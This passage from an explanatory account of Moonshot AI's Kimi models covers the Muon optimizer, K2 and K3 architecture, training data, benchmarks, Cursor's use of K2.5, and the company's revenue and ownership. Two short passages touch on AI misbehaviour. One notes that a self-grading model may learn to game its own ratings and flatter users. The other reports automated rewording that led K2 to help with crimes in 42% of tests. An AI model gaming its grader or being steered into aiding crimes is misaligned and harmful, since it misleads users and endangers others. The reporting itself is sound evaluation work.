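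Yang gave two main aims for K2 when Zhang Xiaojun interviewed him again in the summer of 2025. He wanted the model to learn more from each token of training data, because the supply of good data was growing slowly, and to work well as an agent. He compared a model that only reasons to a brain in a vat, because it can think for a long time but, unlike an agent, doesn't find out how the world responds.

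This was a change of emphasis from early 2024. In *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, he called AGI and the product two equal goals and warned that a company that neglected its users might never reach AGI. But he also said that improving the base model still helped language models far more than collecting user data did, and that user data lost most of its value whenever a better model came out. By that reasoning, it made little sense to spend money acquiring users for a model that would soon be obsolete.

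### The Muon optimizer

The first published result of the new emphasis concerned how models are trained. After each batch of text, a program called an optimizer calculates how to change the model's parameters. It starts from the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors. Most developers used AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts each parameter separately. It divides each parameter's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so parameters with small gradients also change.

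But most of a model's parameters belong to matrices, tables of numbers that transform one list of numbers into another, and the entries of a matrix work together. Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, adjusts a whole matrix at once. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), a Moonshot team that included Yang, adapted it for larger models. At step t, it calculates

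Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Oₜ = (MₜMₜᵀ)^(−1/2) Mₜ

where G is the gradient and M is a running total of recent gradients. The number μ, set to 0.95, makes older gradients count for less. The second line is called orthogonalisation. It keeps the directions of the proposed change but gives them all the same strength.

Take a small example:

M = [2 1; 1 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. This matrix turns the list (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) as it is, so it proposes changes in two independent directions, one three times as strong as the other. Orthogonalising it gives [1 0; 0 1], which has a strength of 1 in both directions. AdamW's first step would make all four entries equal, giving [1 1; 1 1]. That matrix turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), so the weaker direction has disappeared altogether.

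Calculating the exact answer for a large matrix would take too long. Muon instead scales M down to get a starting matrix X, then repeats this step five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

In the example, the strengths of 3 and 1 become about 0.75 and 1.13. The new values aren't exactly equal, but Liu and colleagues found that ten repetitions did not produce a better model than five.

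### Making Muon work in larger models

Muon had worked well in small models, but its advantage shrank when Moonshot trained larger ones on more text. The team found that some parameters kept growing until the number format used in training could no longer store them precisely. To prevent this, the team added weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

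The size of Muon's updates also depended on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change to each entry is √(1/max(A, B)). That is 0.022 for a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 but only 0.011 for one of 2,048 by 8,192, so the larger matrix learns half as fast. The corrected rule is

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η(0.2·√max(A, B)·Oₜ + λWₜ₋₁)

where W is the matrix of parameters, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The square root cancels the effect of shape, and the factor of 0.2 makes Muon's updates about as large as AdamW's. Developers can therefore reuse settings they have already tuned for AdamW, which still handles the parameters that Muon does not.

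The team trained models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with both Muon and AdamW, and fitted a curve to each optimizer's results. The team estimated from these curves that Muon needs about 52% as much computation as AdamW to reach the same loss, which is the basis for the claim that it is twice as efficient. The comparison was fair to AdamW because the researchers searched for its best settings and used the same ones for Muon.

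Muon's advantage may not stay so large in bigger models. The fitted loss is 2.506 × C^(−0.052) for Muon and 2.608 × C^(−0.054) for AdamW, where C is the amount of computation. AdamW's curve falls slightly faster, so Muon's lead would shrink if both curves continued. The exponents are so close that the difference may just be noise. Either way, the experiments don't establish a twofold gain for a model hundreds of times larger.

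The team also used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. At 1.2 trillion tokens, it compared Moonlight with a matching model trained with AdamW. Moonlight scored 37.2% to the other model's 29.3% on HumanEval, a programming test, and 19.8% to 16.1% on a mathematics test. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 60.4% and 60.2%, and on a set of reasoning puzzles Moonlight was two points behind. Muon's benefit therefore varied by test, and it mostly disappeared when the team used Muon only to fine-tune a model that another company had trained.

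*Dion* (2025), a paper on a rival optimizer, used a calculation to question whether Moonshot's version would suit Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Developers split such models across many chips, so different chips would repeat the same orthogonalisation. K2 was larger, but its experts consist of many fairly small matrices, which take less work to orthogonalise. Its engineers also avoided one of the two kinds of splitting that cause the repetition.

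Later work by others supports Muon. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), researchers trained mixture-of-experts models of 30 and 72 billion parameters and found that Muon consistently matched or beat AdamW, especially in programming and common-sense reasoning. According to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used AI software library, Tang Jie's company Zhipu used Muon to train GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.

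### The design of Kimi K2

Moonshot released K2 on 11 July 2025. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's architecture as similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, which had come out the previous December. K2 is sparser, with more experts in total but the same number working on each token.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Activated parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
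| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Experts to choose from | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

In small experiments, the team kept the number of activated parameters fixed and found that adding more experts kept lowering the loss. A model with 8 times as many experts as it used for each token needed 1.69 times as much computation to reach a given loss as a model with 48 times as many. Moonshot stopped at 48 because each increase made the system harder to run.

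The number of attention heads matters more for agents. A head is one of several copies of the attention operation that run in parallel in a layer, each with its own queries and keys. Doubling K2's heads from 64 to 128 would have increased the computation for a text of 128,000 tokens by 83%. In experiments on smaller models, doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%. Because agents need long context windows, Moonshot accepted a slightly higher loss to reduce the computation needed to run the model.

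K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and reference material. To get more out of the best texts, Moonshot had a language model rewrite them in different styles, then checked that the rewrites kept the original meaning. In one experiment, an early version of K2 trained ten times on the same encyclopedia text answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly. When trained once on each of ten different rewrites, it answered 28.9% correctly. Because rewriting can introduce errors, the team rewrote each large collection at most twice.

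K2's pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per activated parameter per token. In early 2024 Yang had said he was "quite confident" of reaching 10²⁶ within a year. K2 came out more than a year later and used about 3% of that amount. Moonshot trained it on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. The company therefore had much to gain from an optimizer that let a model learn more from the same amount of computation.

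### Keeping attention scores under control

Muon had a serious side effect of making attention scores grow very large. When Moonshot used it to train a 53-billion-parameter model, the largest scores soon passed 1,000. A score that far above the others puts nearly all the weight on one token. Scores this large often cause sudden jumps in the loss and can ruin a training run.

Bai and colleagues hypothesize that the problem comes from the property that makes Muon efficient. Its updates are equally strong in every direction, so in their account some are likely to line up with directions in which a matrix is already strong and make them stronger. Attention multiplies queries by keys, so growth in the query and key matrices compounds.

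Existing remedies did not suit K2. One caps the scores after they are calculated, but the queries and keys that produce them can keep growing. Another rescales every query and key, but K2 uses DeepSeek's method of storing keys in compressed form, so the full keys are not available when the model runs.

Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the parameters that produce the queries and keys. For each attention head, the program records the largest score in the current batch:

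S = max(qᵢ·kⱼ) / √d

If S is above a limit τ, which was 100 for K2, the program calculates γ = τ/S after the optimizer's update and then applies

W_q ← √γ·W_q and W_k ← √γ·W_k

W_q and W_k are the matrices that turn a token's hidden state into its query and key. If the largest score is 400, γ is 100/400, or one quarter, and its square root is one half. The program halves both matrices, which halves every query and key. Their product falls to a quarter of its size, so the score of 400 becomes 100. The adjustment affects only later batches.

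K2 needs a different version because each of its queries and keys has two parts. One part depends on the token's content, and the program halves it in both the query and the key, as above. The other part encodes position, and all the heads in a layer share the key's copy of it. Shrinking that shared part would disturb heads that are working normally, so the program leaves it unchanged and cuts the query's positional part to a quarter. The content product and the position product therefore both still fall to a quarter of their old size.

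Moonshot calls the combination of Muon, weight decay, the corrected update size and QK-Clip "MuonClip". During the first 70,000 of K2's roughly 230,000 training steps, 12.7% of the heads went over the limit at least once. After that none did, so QK-Clip had no further effect. The loss never jumped suddenly during the run. Moonshot did not train a second K2 without QK-Clip, so nobody knows whether that run would have failed. Still, QK-Clip was a reasonable precaution given the trouble with the 53-billion-parameter model. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model, a much stricter limit of 30 made almost no difference to the loss.

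### Teaching K2 to use tools

Ordinary text contains few complete records of somebody using software to finish a long task, so Moonshot manufactured them. The process had several steps:

1. The team collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had language models invent over 20,000 more, in fields such as finance and robot control.
2. It created thousands of agents by combining different instructions with different sets of tools.
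3. It generated tasks for each agent, each with a written list of what counts as success.
4. A language model played the user, and a simulator played the tools, keeping track of every change and sometimes producing failures.
5. Another language model judged each record against the list, and the team kept only the successes.

In such a record, an agent might have to move a customer's flight. The agent looks up the booking, finds that the new flight is full, asks the simulated customer about another day and changes the booking. The simulator has to store the change, or the agent's next search would return the wrong result. Moonshot produced tens of thousands of examples this way. A simulator can behave differently from real software, so for programming tasks Moonshot ran the code in real, isolated computing environments and used the results of actual tests.

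K2 first learned to imitate these examples and others. Moonshot then trained it with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task together, using the formula and partial rollouts from K1.5. For mathematics, logic and programming, a program could check the answers, and Moonshot chose problems that the model solved sometimes but not always. Moonshot could run over 10,000 programming environments at once. Each answer had a token limit that depended on the kind of task, and the model lost reward for going over it.

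No program can check whether a story is good, so for tasks like creative writing K2 ranked its own answers by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. A model that grades its own work may learn to produce answers that it rates highly but that are not good. To limit this, the team kept training K2's judgement on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that the improvement would carry over to tasks without them. The criteria also penalised answers that flattered the user or explained why they were good. Bai and colleagues admit that the criteria discouraged phrases such as "I might be wrong", so K2 may sound more certain than it should.

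### Results, licence and reception

Moonshot compared K2 with other models that answered without long reasoning. These models are now well out of date, but the scores show where K2 stood in July 2025.

| Test | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), one attempt | 65.8 | 38.8 | 72.5 | 54.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 53.7 | 46.9 | 47.4 | 44.7 |
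| τ²-bench, telecom support | 65.8 | 32.5 | 57.0 | 38.6 |
| τ²-bench, retail support | 70.6 | 69.1 | 81.8 | 74.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 49.5 | 46.7 | 33.9 | 37.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.5 | 89.4 | 92.9 | 90.4 |

K2 was far better than DeepSeek-V3 at repairing software and came fairly close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose weights were not public. It was no better than V3 on general knowledge. The mathematics scores overstate how well K2 compared with Opus 4, because Moonshot's comparison switched off Opus 4's ability to reason at length before answering. Moonshot added long reasoning to its own model in November, with K2 Thinking.

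Moonshot's report overstates some of K2's results. Moonshot claims that K2 is well ahead of every competitor on two tests of tool use, τ²-bench and ACEBench. But in the report's own table, GPT-4.1 scores 80.1% on ACEBench and K2 scores 76.5%, and Opus 4 averages two points higher than K2 over the three parts of τ²-bench. Moonshot also reports that K2 sometimes wrote far too much when a problem was hard or a tool's description was unclear, and that it was less successful at building a complete program from a single request than when it worked step by step as an agent.

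Moonshot also tested whether people could trick K2 into helping with crimes. K2 passed every test that used plain requests, but only 58% of those in which a program kept rewording the request. DeepSeek's models did worse, passing about a quarter or less. The tests used only a few prompts for each type of crime. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also retrain it to refuse less.

K2's licence is the MIT licence with one extra condition. A company must display "Kimi K2" prominently in any product built on the model that has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Nearly everyone else could use, change and sell K2 freely. The condition brings Moonshot no money, but it would prevent a giant such as Tencent from building a popular product on K2 without saying so, as companies could with R1.

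K2 got the kind of attention that K1.5 had missed. Gibney's Nature article *'Another DeepSeek moment'* (2025) reported the excitement. By 17 July, K2 was the highest-ranked open model on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and fifth overall after about 3,000 votes. *Moonshot AI's Founder*, a newsletter profile of Yang, describes K2 as China's first open model with a trillion parameters and the first to overtake R1 in popularity. However, share prices did not fall as they had in January, and the interest came mainly from programmers.

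### Whether DeepSeek forced the change

Moonshot's K1.5 came out on the same day as DeepSeek's R1, so Moonshot had developed its reinforcement learning independently rather than copying DeepSeek's. Although Moonshot dropped the K1 line, K2 reused its reinforcement learning, and K1.5 generated some of K2's training examples.

Moonshot AI probably also began its work on Muon before R1's release on 20 January 2025. It released Moonlight and its version of the optimizer about five weeks later, in February. A large company could train a model of Moonlight's size in that time, but the team had also tested AdamW's settings, found and fixed two problems with Muon and trained a series of smaller models.

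DeepSeek had a large technical influence on K2 through V3, not R1. Moonlight used a small version of V3's architecture, and K2 has the same number of layers and active experts as V3 and compresses keys in the same way. Moonshot could borrow these designs because DeepSeek had published them.

The evidence that DeepSeek influenced Moonshot is much stronger for open weights. In a February 2024 interview with Zhang Xiaojun, Yang argued that publishing a leading model would probably make no sense, and that companies that had fallen behind were more likely to do so. Moonshot later shared some of the software and data behind Mooncake, the system that runs Kimi, but it did not publish K1.5's weights when it introduced the model on the same day DeepSeek published R1's. Five weeks later it published the weights of Moonlight, and in July those of its best model, Kimi K2.

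Yang may not have changed his mind about the principle. By the summer of 2025 Kimi was seventh in the rankings, so by his own argument Moonshot now had good reason to publish. DeepSeek's success had helped put Moonshot in that position, and had also shown how much a company could gain from giving a model away.

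## K2 Thinking to K2.7, revenue and how the company is run

Kimi K2 could use tools, but it did not reason at length before answering. On 6 November 2025 Moonshot released K2 Thinking, which reasons about a task, calls a tool such as a web search, and reasons about the result before calling the next tool. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the web page that came with the weights, the model can make 200 to 300 calls in a row this way. By June 2026 Moonshot had also released K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code, and over the same months its revenue grew from almost nothing to a rate of hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

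Long runs are hard because mistakes accumulate. If a model had a 1% chance of going irrecoverably wrong at each call, it would get through 300 calls only about 5% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, it would succeed about 74% of the time.

The next table compares three generations of Kimi with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when K2.5 came out. Most figures come from Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026).

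| Test | Kimi K2 | K2 Thinking | K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 49.5 | 94.5 | 96.1 | 92.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 53.7 | 82.6 | 85.0 | 82.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 65.8 | 71.3 | 76.8 | 80.9 |

Long reasoning nearly doubled Kimi's score in mathematics but helped much less with fixing software. It was also slow. K2 Thinking wrote about 30,000 tokens for each AIME problem, twice as many as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Users complained about the wait, and Yang replied that the model was built to put performance first and that later versions would use fewer tokens.

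Moonshot's remedy, Toggle, alternates between rounds of reinforcement learning with and without a token budget. In the rounds with a budget, an answer that exceeds it gets no reward, but only on problems the model already solves fairly often. The other rounds are included so that the model keeps its ability to reason at length when a problem needs it. When Moonshot tested Toggle on K2 Thinking, answers became 25% to 30% shorter with little loss of accuracy.

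K2 Thinking also stores each parameter in 4 bits, where developers often use 16. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so a small group of parameters usually shares a scale by which those values are multiplied. If the scale is 0.01, a parameter of 0.034 becomes 3 × 0.01, or 0.03. At 4 bits each, 1.04 trillion parameters take up about 520 GB instead of 2,080 GB, although some parts of a model usually need more precise numbers. Rounding a finished model can make it worse, so Moonshot applied the rounding during post-training to let the model adapt.

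### The $4.6 million figure

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* relays a CNBC report, based on one unnamed source, that training had cost about $4.6 million. It gives this as the cost of "the Kimi K2 model", while other outlets applied the figure to K2 Thinking. Yang took a question about the figure in a public question session on Reddit that month. He replied that it "is not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because much of it went on research and experiments, according to Lv (2025) in *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*. He did not offer another figure.

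The $4.6 million figure is plausible for a single training run. DeepSeek's final run for V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and, by DeepSeek's account, cost $5.6 million. At the same cost per operation, K2's pre-training would have cost about $5 million. The $4.6 million would then not cover the reinforcement learning that turned K2 into K2 Thinking, or salaries, data and failed experiments, so it is a poor guide to what Moonshot spent on the model.

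### Images and video in K2.5

Moonshot released K2.5 in late January 2026. To make it, the company took a version of K2 from near the end of pre-training and trained it on another 15 trillion tokens of text, images and video, roughly doubling the computation used to train the model. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns small patches of an image into lists of numbers that the language model can process like tokens. For video, the encoder processes frames in groups of up to four and averages each group, so about four times as much video fits into the context window.

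Developers often add images late in pre-training and in large amounts. Moonshot compared this with adding them from the start, keeping images at a tenth of training tokens in each case. Starting early worked better, though usually by a small margin. With images from the start, the model scored 65.7 for reading text in images and 24.8 for programming, compared with 61.5 and 24.0 when all the images came in the last fifth of training.

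Moonshot used only text examples in the first stage of K2.5's post-training. The model still learned to work with pictures, partly by writing short programs that crop them or measure and count things in them. Later reinforcement learning on visual tasks also raised its scores on three text-only tests by about two points each. Bai and colleagues attribute these gains to the visual training, but they don't compare it with the same amount of extra training on text alone.

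### Training a model to delegate

K2.5 can divide a job among sub-agents, which are further copies of a Kimi model. Moonshot calls this an agent swarm. The copy in charge, the orchestrator, has one tool for creating a sub-agent with its own instructions and another for giving it a task. An agent working alone takes one step at a time and collects everything it finds in a single context window, but each sub-agent has its own window and sends back only its result. VentureBeat puts the limit at 100 sub-agents at once.

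In one demonstration, Moonshot gave K2.5 a 24-hour recording, in 32 files, of somebody playing the video game *Black Myth: Wukong* from beginning to end. The orchestrator created 32 sub-agents, one for each file, to note the main events and the moments when the player's character gained a level. It then combined their notes into a web page with a timeline and video clips.

Moonshot used reinforcement learning, rather than written rules, to teach the model when to split a job. The training tasks were ones that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searching many unrelated sources, and the instructions did not tell the model to use sub-agents. Training adjusted only the orchestrator's parameters. If the sub-agents had been trained too, one that made a mistake would have been rewarded whenever the others still got the final answer right, and one that did its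 job well would have gone unrewarded whenever the others failed.

The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf measures how well it completed the whole task. The other two terms deal with opposite kinds of failure:

- r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents. Without it, the orchestrator tended to settle into doing everything alone and never found out whether delegating would have been better.
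- r_finish rewards the share of assigned subtasks that sub-agents complete. It discourages the orchestrator from creating crowds of sub-agents with no sensible division of work, just to collect the first reward.

An orchestrator could still earn both by handing out trivial jobs. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the result of the whole task counted.

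The step limit also discourages needless splitting. Moonshot counts what it calls critical steps:

critical steps = Σₜ (mₜ + max(s₁ₜ, s₂ₜ, …))

t numbers the stages of the job, m is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the numbers of steps taken by the sub-agents working in parallel. Of the sub-agents in each stage, only the slowest counts.

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to create three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 40 steps, and then one step to write the answer. The total is 1 + 40 + 1 = 42. Dividing the 10-step job among five sub-agents leaves the total at 42, but dividing the 40-step job into two jobs of 20 steps cuts it to 22.

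### How much the swarm helped

Moonshot measured the time saved on WideSearch, a test in which an agent must collect many separate facts from the web. To reach a score of 30%, the swarm needed a third of the time a single agent took. To reach 70%, it needed less than a quarter, the basis for Moonshot's claim of "up to 4.5×". These figures measure elapsed time, not total computation, and a customer who pays by the token pays for every sub-agent's work.

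The swarm also improved accuracy. It raised K2.5's score on WideSearch from 72.7% to 79.0%, and on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 60.6% to 78.4%. But the BrowseComp comparison overstates the swarm's advantage, because the single agent failed automatically whenever it ran out of context window. When Moonshot let it discard old material and continue, it scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm.

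K2.6 extended the same approach, and Moonshot released its weights on 20 April 2026. EqualOcean, a Chinese business research firm, says the model can use up to 300 sub-agents and program for 13 hours without interruption. K2.7 Code, a version for programmers, was the last in the series before K3.

### Composer 2

The clearest evidence that K2.5 was useful outside Moonshot came from Cursor, an American program for writing software with AI. Investors had valued its maker at $29.3 billion. In March 2026 the company launched Composer 2, a programming model that it presented as its own, without mentioning K2.5. A developer called Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a server that could record it, and found that the model identifier in the requests included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Fynn's post, which told Cursor to "at least rename the model ID", got 2.6 million views.

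Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection within hours, and Aman Sanger, a co-founder, admitted that Cursor should have disclosed it at launch. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi provided the foundation. It added that Cursor had access through "an authorized commercial partnership" with Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others.

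Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names K2.5 as the base model and explains the choice. Cursor tested candidates on their knowledge of programming, their ability to predict Cursor's own code and their ability to track a program's changing state, and also considered how fast they would run. It then continued K2.5's pre-training on mostly code and used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real Cursor sessions.

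Robinson said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor was improving a model that could already program well, so that figure may understate Moonshot's contribution to Composer 2's ability. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of repairing software in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, and Moonshot had reported 73.0% for K2.5. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command-line terminal, where Composer 2 scored 61.7% and K2.5 scored 50.8%. The comparison is rough because the companies used different supporting software and Moonshot ran the terminal test with long reasoning switched off.

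VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may also have broken K2.5's licence, which, like K2's, requires very large products to display the model's name. But a separate commercial agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, and the terms of Cursor's agreement are not public. Cursor kept using the model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Composer 2.5 also started from K2.5's weights. Members of Congress later questioned Cursor's maker about its use of Chinese models.

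VentureBeat argues that Cursor had few alternatives, because no American company offered an open model of similar size. OpenAI's largest open model activated 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 32 billion for K2.5. Price mattered to other customers. The delivery company DoorDash gave K2.6 what its technology chief called "lower-level work", according to Fortune (2026). Thinking Machines, an American AI laboratory, used K2.5, whose weights anyone could download, to generate some of the early post-training data for its first model, Inkling. This is a form of distillation.

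### The jump in revenue

Publishing Kimi's weights brings in no money by itself, but Moonshot can charge for running the model because few customers have enough chips to run it themselves. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes five subscription tiers, which include the programming tool Kimi Code and have different usage limits. Businesses that connect their own software to Kimi pay by the token.

Demand rose sharply after Moonshot released K2.5. About a month later, in early March 2026, the company's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars, or to pay in advance, if Moonshot would reserve computing power for them. TechNode (2026) quotes Wang Xinyu, a partner at the investment arm of the delivery company Meituan,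 as saying that annual recurring revenue passed $200 million in April.

A company usually calculates annual recurring revenue by multiplying its latest monthly revenue by 12, so $200 million means about $17 million in April. That would be about seven times what an investor reported as Moonshot's revenue for all of 2024, $2.4 million. The annual figure could fall quickly, because customers who pay by the token can switch to a competitor at any time.

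Some accounts instead give $300 million for April, citing a TechCrunch article from early May. This looks like a mistake, since The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, quotes the article's statement that revenue "topped $200 million in April". Curry (2026), in *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M*, dates the $300 million to July, which fits the rest of the evidence.

Nobody has published audited accounts to support either number, and the people who gave the April figure had an interest in it. Wang's firm led Moonshot's next funding round. Bloomberg's *Kimi chatbot maker Moonshot AI valued at US$20 bil in Meituan-led round* relies on a statement from HF Capital, which advised some of the investors.

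EqualOcean attributes the growth mainly to a surge in paid subscriptions and in requests from other companies' software. Gordon (2026) writes in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that K2.5 and K2.6 caught on with Silicon Valley developers because they were good at programming and cost much less than Claude. This supports Yang's decision to spend on the model instead of on advertising.

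### From $4.3 billion to $20 billion

Investors responded even faster than customers. At the end of 2025 Moonshot raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion, up from $3.3 billion in August 2024. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation* (2026) reports three more rounds in early 2026, totaling $1.9 billion.

In May, Moonshot raised about $2 billion more at a valuation of more than $20 billion. Meituan's investment arm led the round with over $200 million. The other investors included China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company. By June, Moonshot was seeking money at a valuation of $30 billion, about seven times its value six months earlier.

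The $20 billion valuation was roughly 100 times Moonshot's annual recurring revenue. That price makes sense only if investors expected revenue to keep growing very quickly, or expected to sell at a higher price through a stock market listing. Moonshot needed the money because it was training a much larger model and already had more demand than it could serve.

### Staff and working habits

Moonshot had about 300 employees by 2026, up from 80 in early 2024. NDTV, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, says the company avoids titles and hierarchy. Yang's motto is "direct communication". The conference rooms have names such as Led Zeppelin, Metallica and Bob Dylan, and some people wear slippers at work. NDTV attributes this culture to Yang's time in the United States.

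Moonshot does have some hierarchy, with a chief executive, a president and a chief technology officer. But the K2.5 report lists more than 300 contributors, including Yang, in alphabetical order without giving their roles. Other AI companies publish similar lists, so this is only slight evidence of how Moonshot makes decisions.

### What Yang owns

Caixin Global reports that Yang holds 51.8% of Moonshot's main Chinese entity, but his share of the whole business, which investors valued at $20 billion, is probably different. Chinese technology companies with foreign investors often have an offshore parent company, commonly in the Cayman Islands, and the investors buy shares in that parent. The founders remain the registered owners of a Chinese company that holds the local licences, while contracts give the parent control over it and a right to its profits. Moonshot appears to be set up this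 way, but its contracts are not public.

Yang also cannot own 51.8% of the whole business if Moonshot raised its money by issuing new shares. Alibaba held about 36% after its investment in early 2024. Even if Yang had owned all of the other 64%, the rounds of August 2024, late 2025 and May 2026 would have reduced his share to about 46%, before counting the three rounds in early 2026. He shared that 64% with the other founders, Recurrent and earlier investors, so his stake must be considerably smaller.

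Yang's 51.8% stake makes him the majority owner on paper of the company that operates in China, which normally gives him a strong say in who runs it. The figure does not show how many votes he has in the parent, where founders sometimes hold shares with extra voting rights. Multiplying it by Moonshot's valuation would also greatly overstate his wealth. A public listing document would have to disclose his actual stake.

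## How Kimi K3 was built

While selling K2.5 and K2.6, Moonshot was developing K3, a model more than two and a half times as large. It published a 47-page technical report on K3 along with the model's weights on 27 July 2026, eleven days after the launch. Much of K3's design deals with problems that get worse as models grow. Long text takes too much memory and computation, and very large networks tend to become unstable in training.

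### Why Moonshot made the model bigger

A developer can get a better model by training a larger one on more data, or by giving an existing one more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and longer agent tasks. Moonshot argues in its report that developers of open models had made fast progress with the second approach but not the first, since most of their models still had about one trillion parameters. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, in the newsletter genaiassembling, summarises the worry that if everybody applied similar post-training to models of similar size, open models would end up about equally good while the best closed models moved further ahead.

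This is plausible but hard to test. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the sizes of their models secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of their lead comes from size. DeepSeek had also already passed one trillion parameters with V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion but activates only 49 billion per token. DeepSeek had concentrated on reducing the compute needed to process long text, while Moonshot wanted to do that and build a bigger model.

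| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Activated parameters | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Layers with full attention | 61 | 24 |
| Attention heads | 64 | 96 |
| Experts to choose from | 384 | 896 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 16 |
| Shared experts, which process every token | 1 | 2 |
| Length of the list each chosen expert receives | 7,168 | 3,584 |
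| Context window | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |

K3 has 2.7 times as many parameters as K2 but activates 3.2 times as many for each token. It therefore uses a larger share of its parameters, 3.7% instead of 3.1%, even though it uses a smaller share of its experts. Attention accounts for much of the increase. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a post from the group behind a popular program for running models, puts K3's attention weights at about 72 gigabytes. At two bytes each, that is about 36 billion parameters, more than K2 activates in total.

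K3's 2.78 trillion parameters would need about 5.6 terabytes of memory at 16 bits each, but take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The download is somewhat bigger, at about 1.6 terabytes if all 96 weight files are close to the usual 17 gigabytes. The extra comes partly from the scales that groups of 4-bit numbers share, and partly from the parts that Moonshot AI kept at higher precision, including attention, the shared experts and the routers. Moonshot applied the 4-bit rounding during post-training, as it did with K2 Thinking.

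### Kimi Delta Attention

Full attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) instead keeps a fixed-size table, called the state, which takes up as much memory after a million tokens as after ten.

KDA belongs to a family of methods called linear attention, which leave out the softmax function. Without softmax, the output for a query q is

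Σᵢ (q·kᵢ)vᵢ = Sᵀq, where S = Σᵢ kᵢvᵢᵀ

The product kᵢvᵢᵀ is a table of every number in the key multiplied by every number in the value. The model adds this table to S when token i arrives, and can then discard the key and the value. In K3 each key and value has 128 numbers, so each attention head's state is a 128-by-128 table. Softmax attention can't use this shortcut because the weight it gives one token depends on the query and on all the other keys.

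Simply adding everything up causes trouble, however. If a document says that a meeting is on Tuesday and later moves it to Thursday, the state adds both days under similar keys, and a query about the meeting returns a blend of the two. An earlier method called DeltaNet removes the old value before adding the new one. Gated DeltaNet also makes the whole state fade over time, at a rate that the model sets for each token. KDA gives each of the 128 rows its own rate:

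Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here αₜ is a list of 128 numbers between 0 and 1, and Diag(αₜ) multiplies each row of the state by one of them. I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. The number βₜ, also between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the new token changes the state. The update has three steps:

1. Forgetting: the model multiplies each row by its rate, so rows with low rates fade quickly.
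2. Erasing: it works out what the state would now return for the new key, and removes a share βₜ of that.
3. Writing: it adds the new value under the same key, also multiplied by βₜ.

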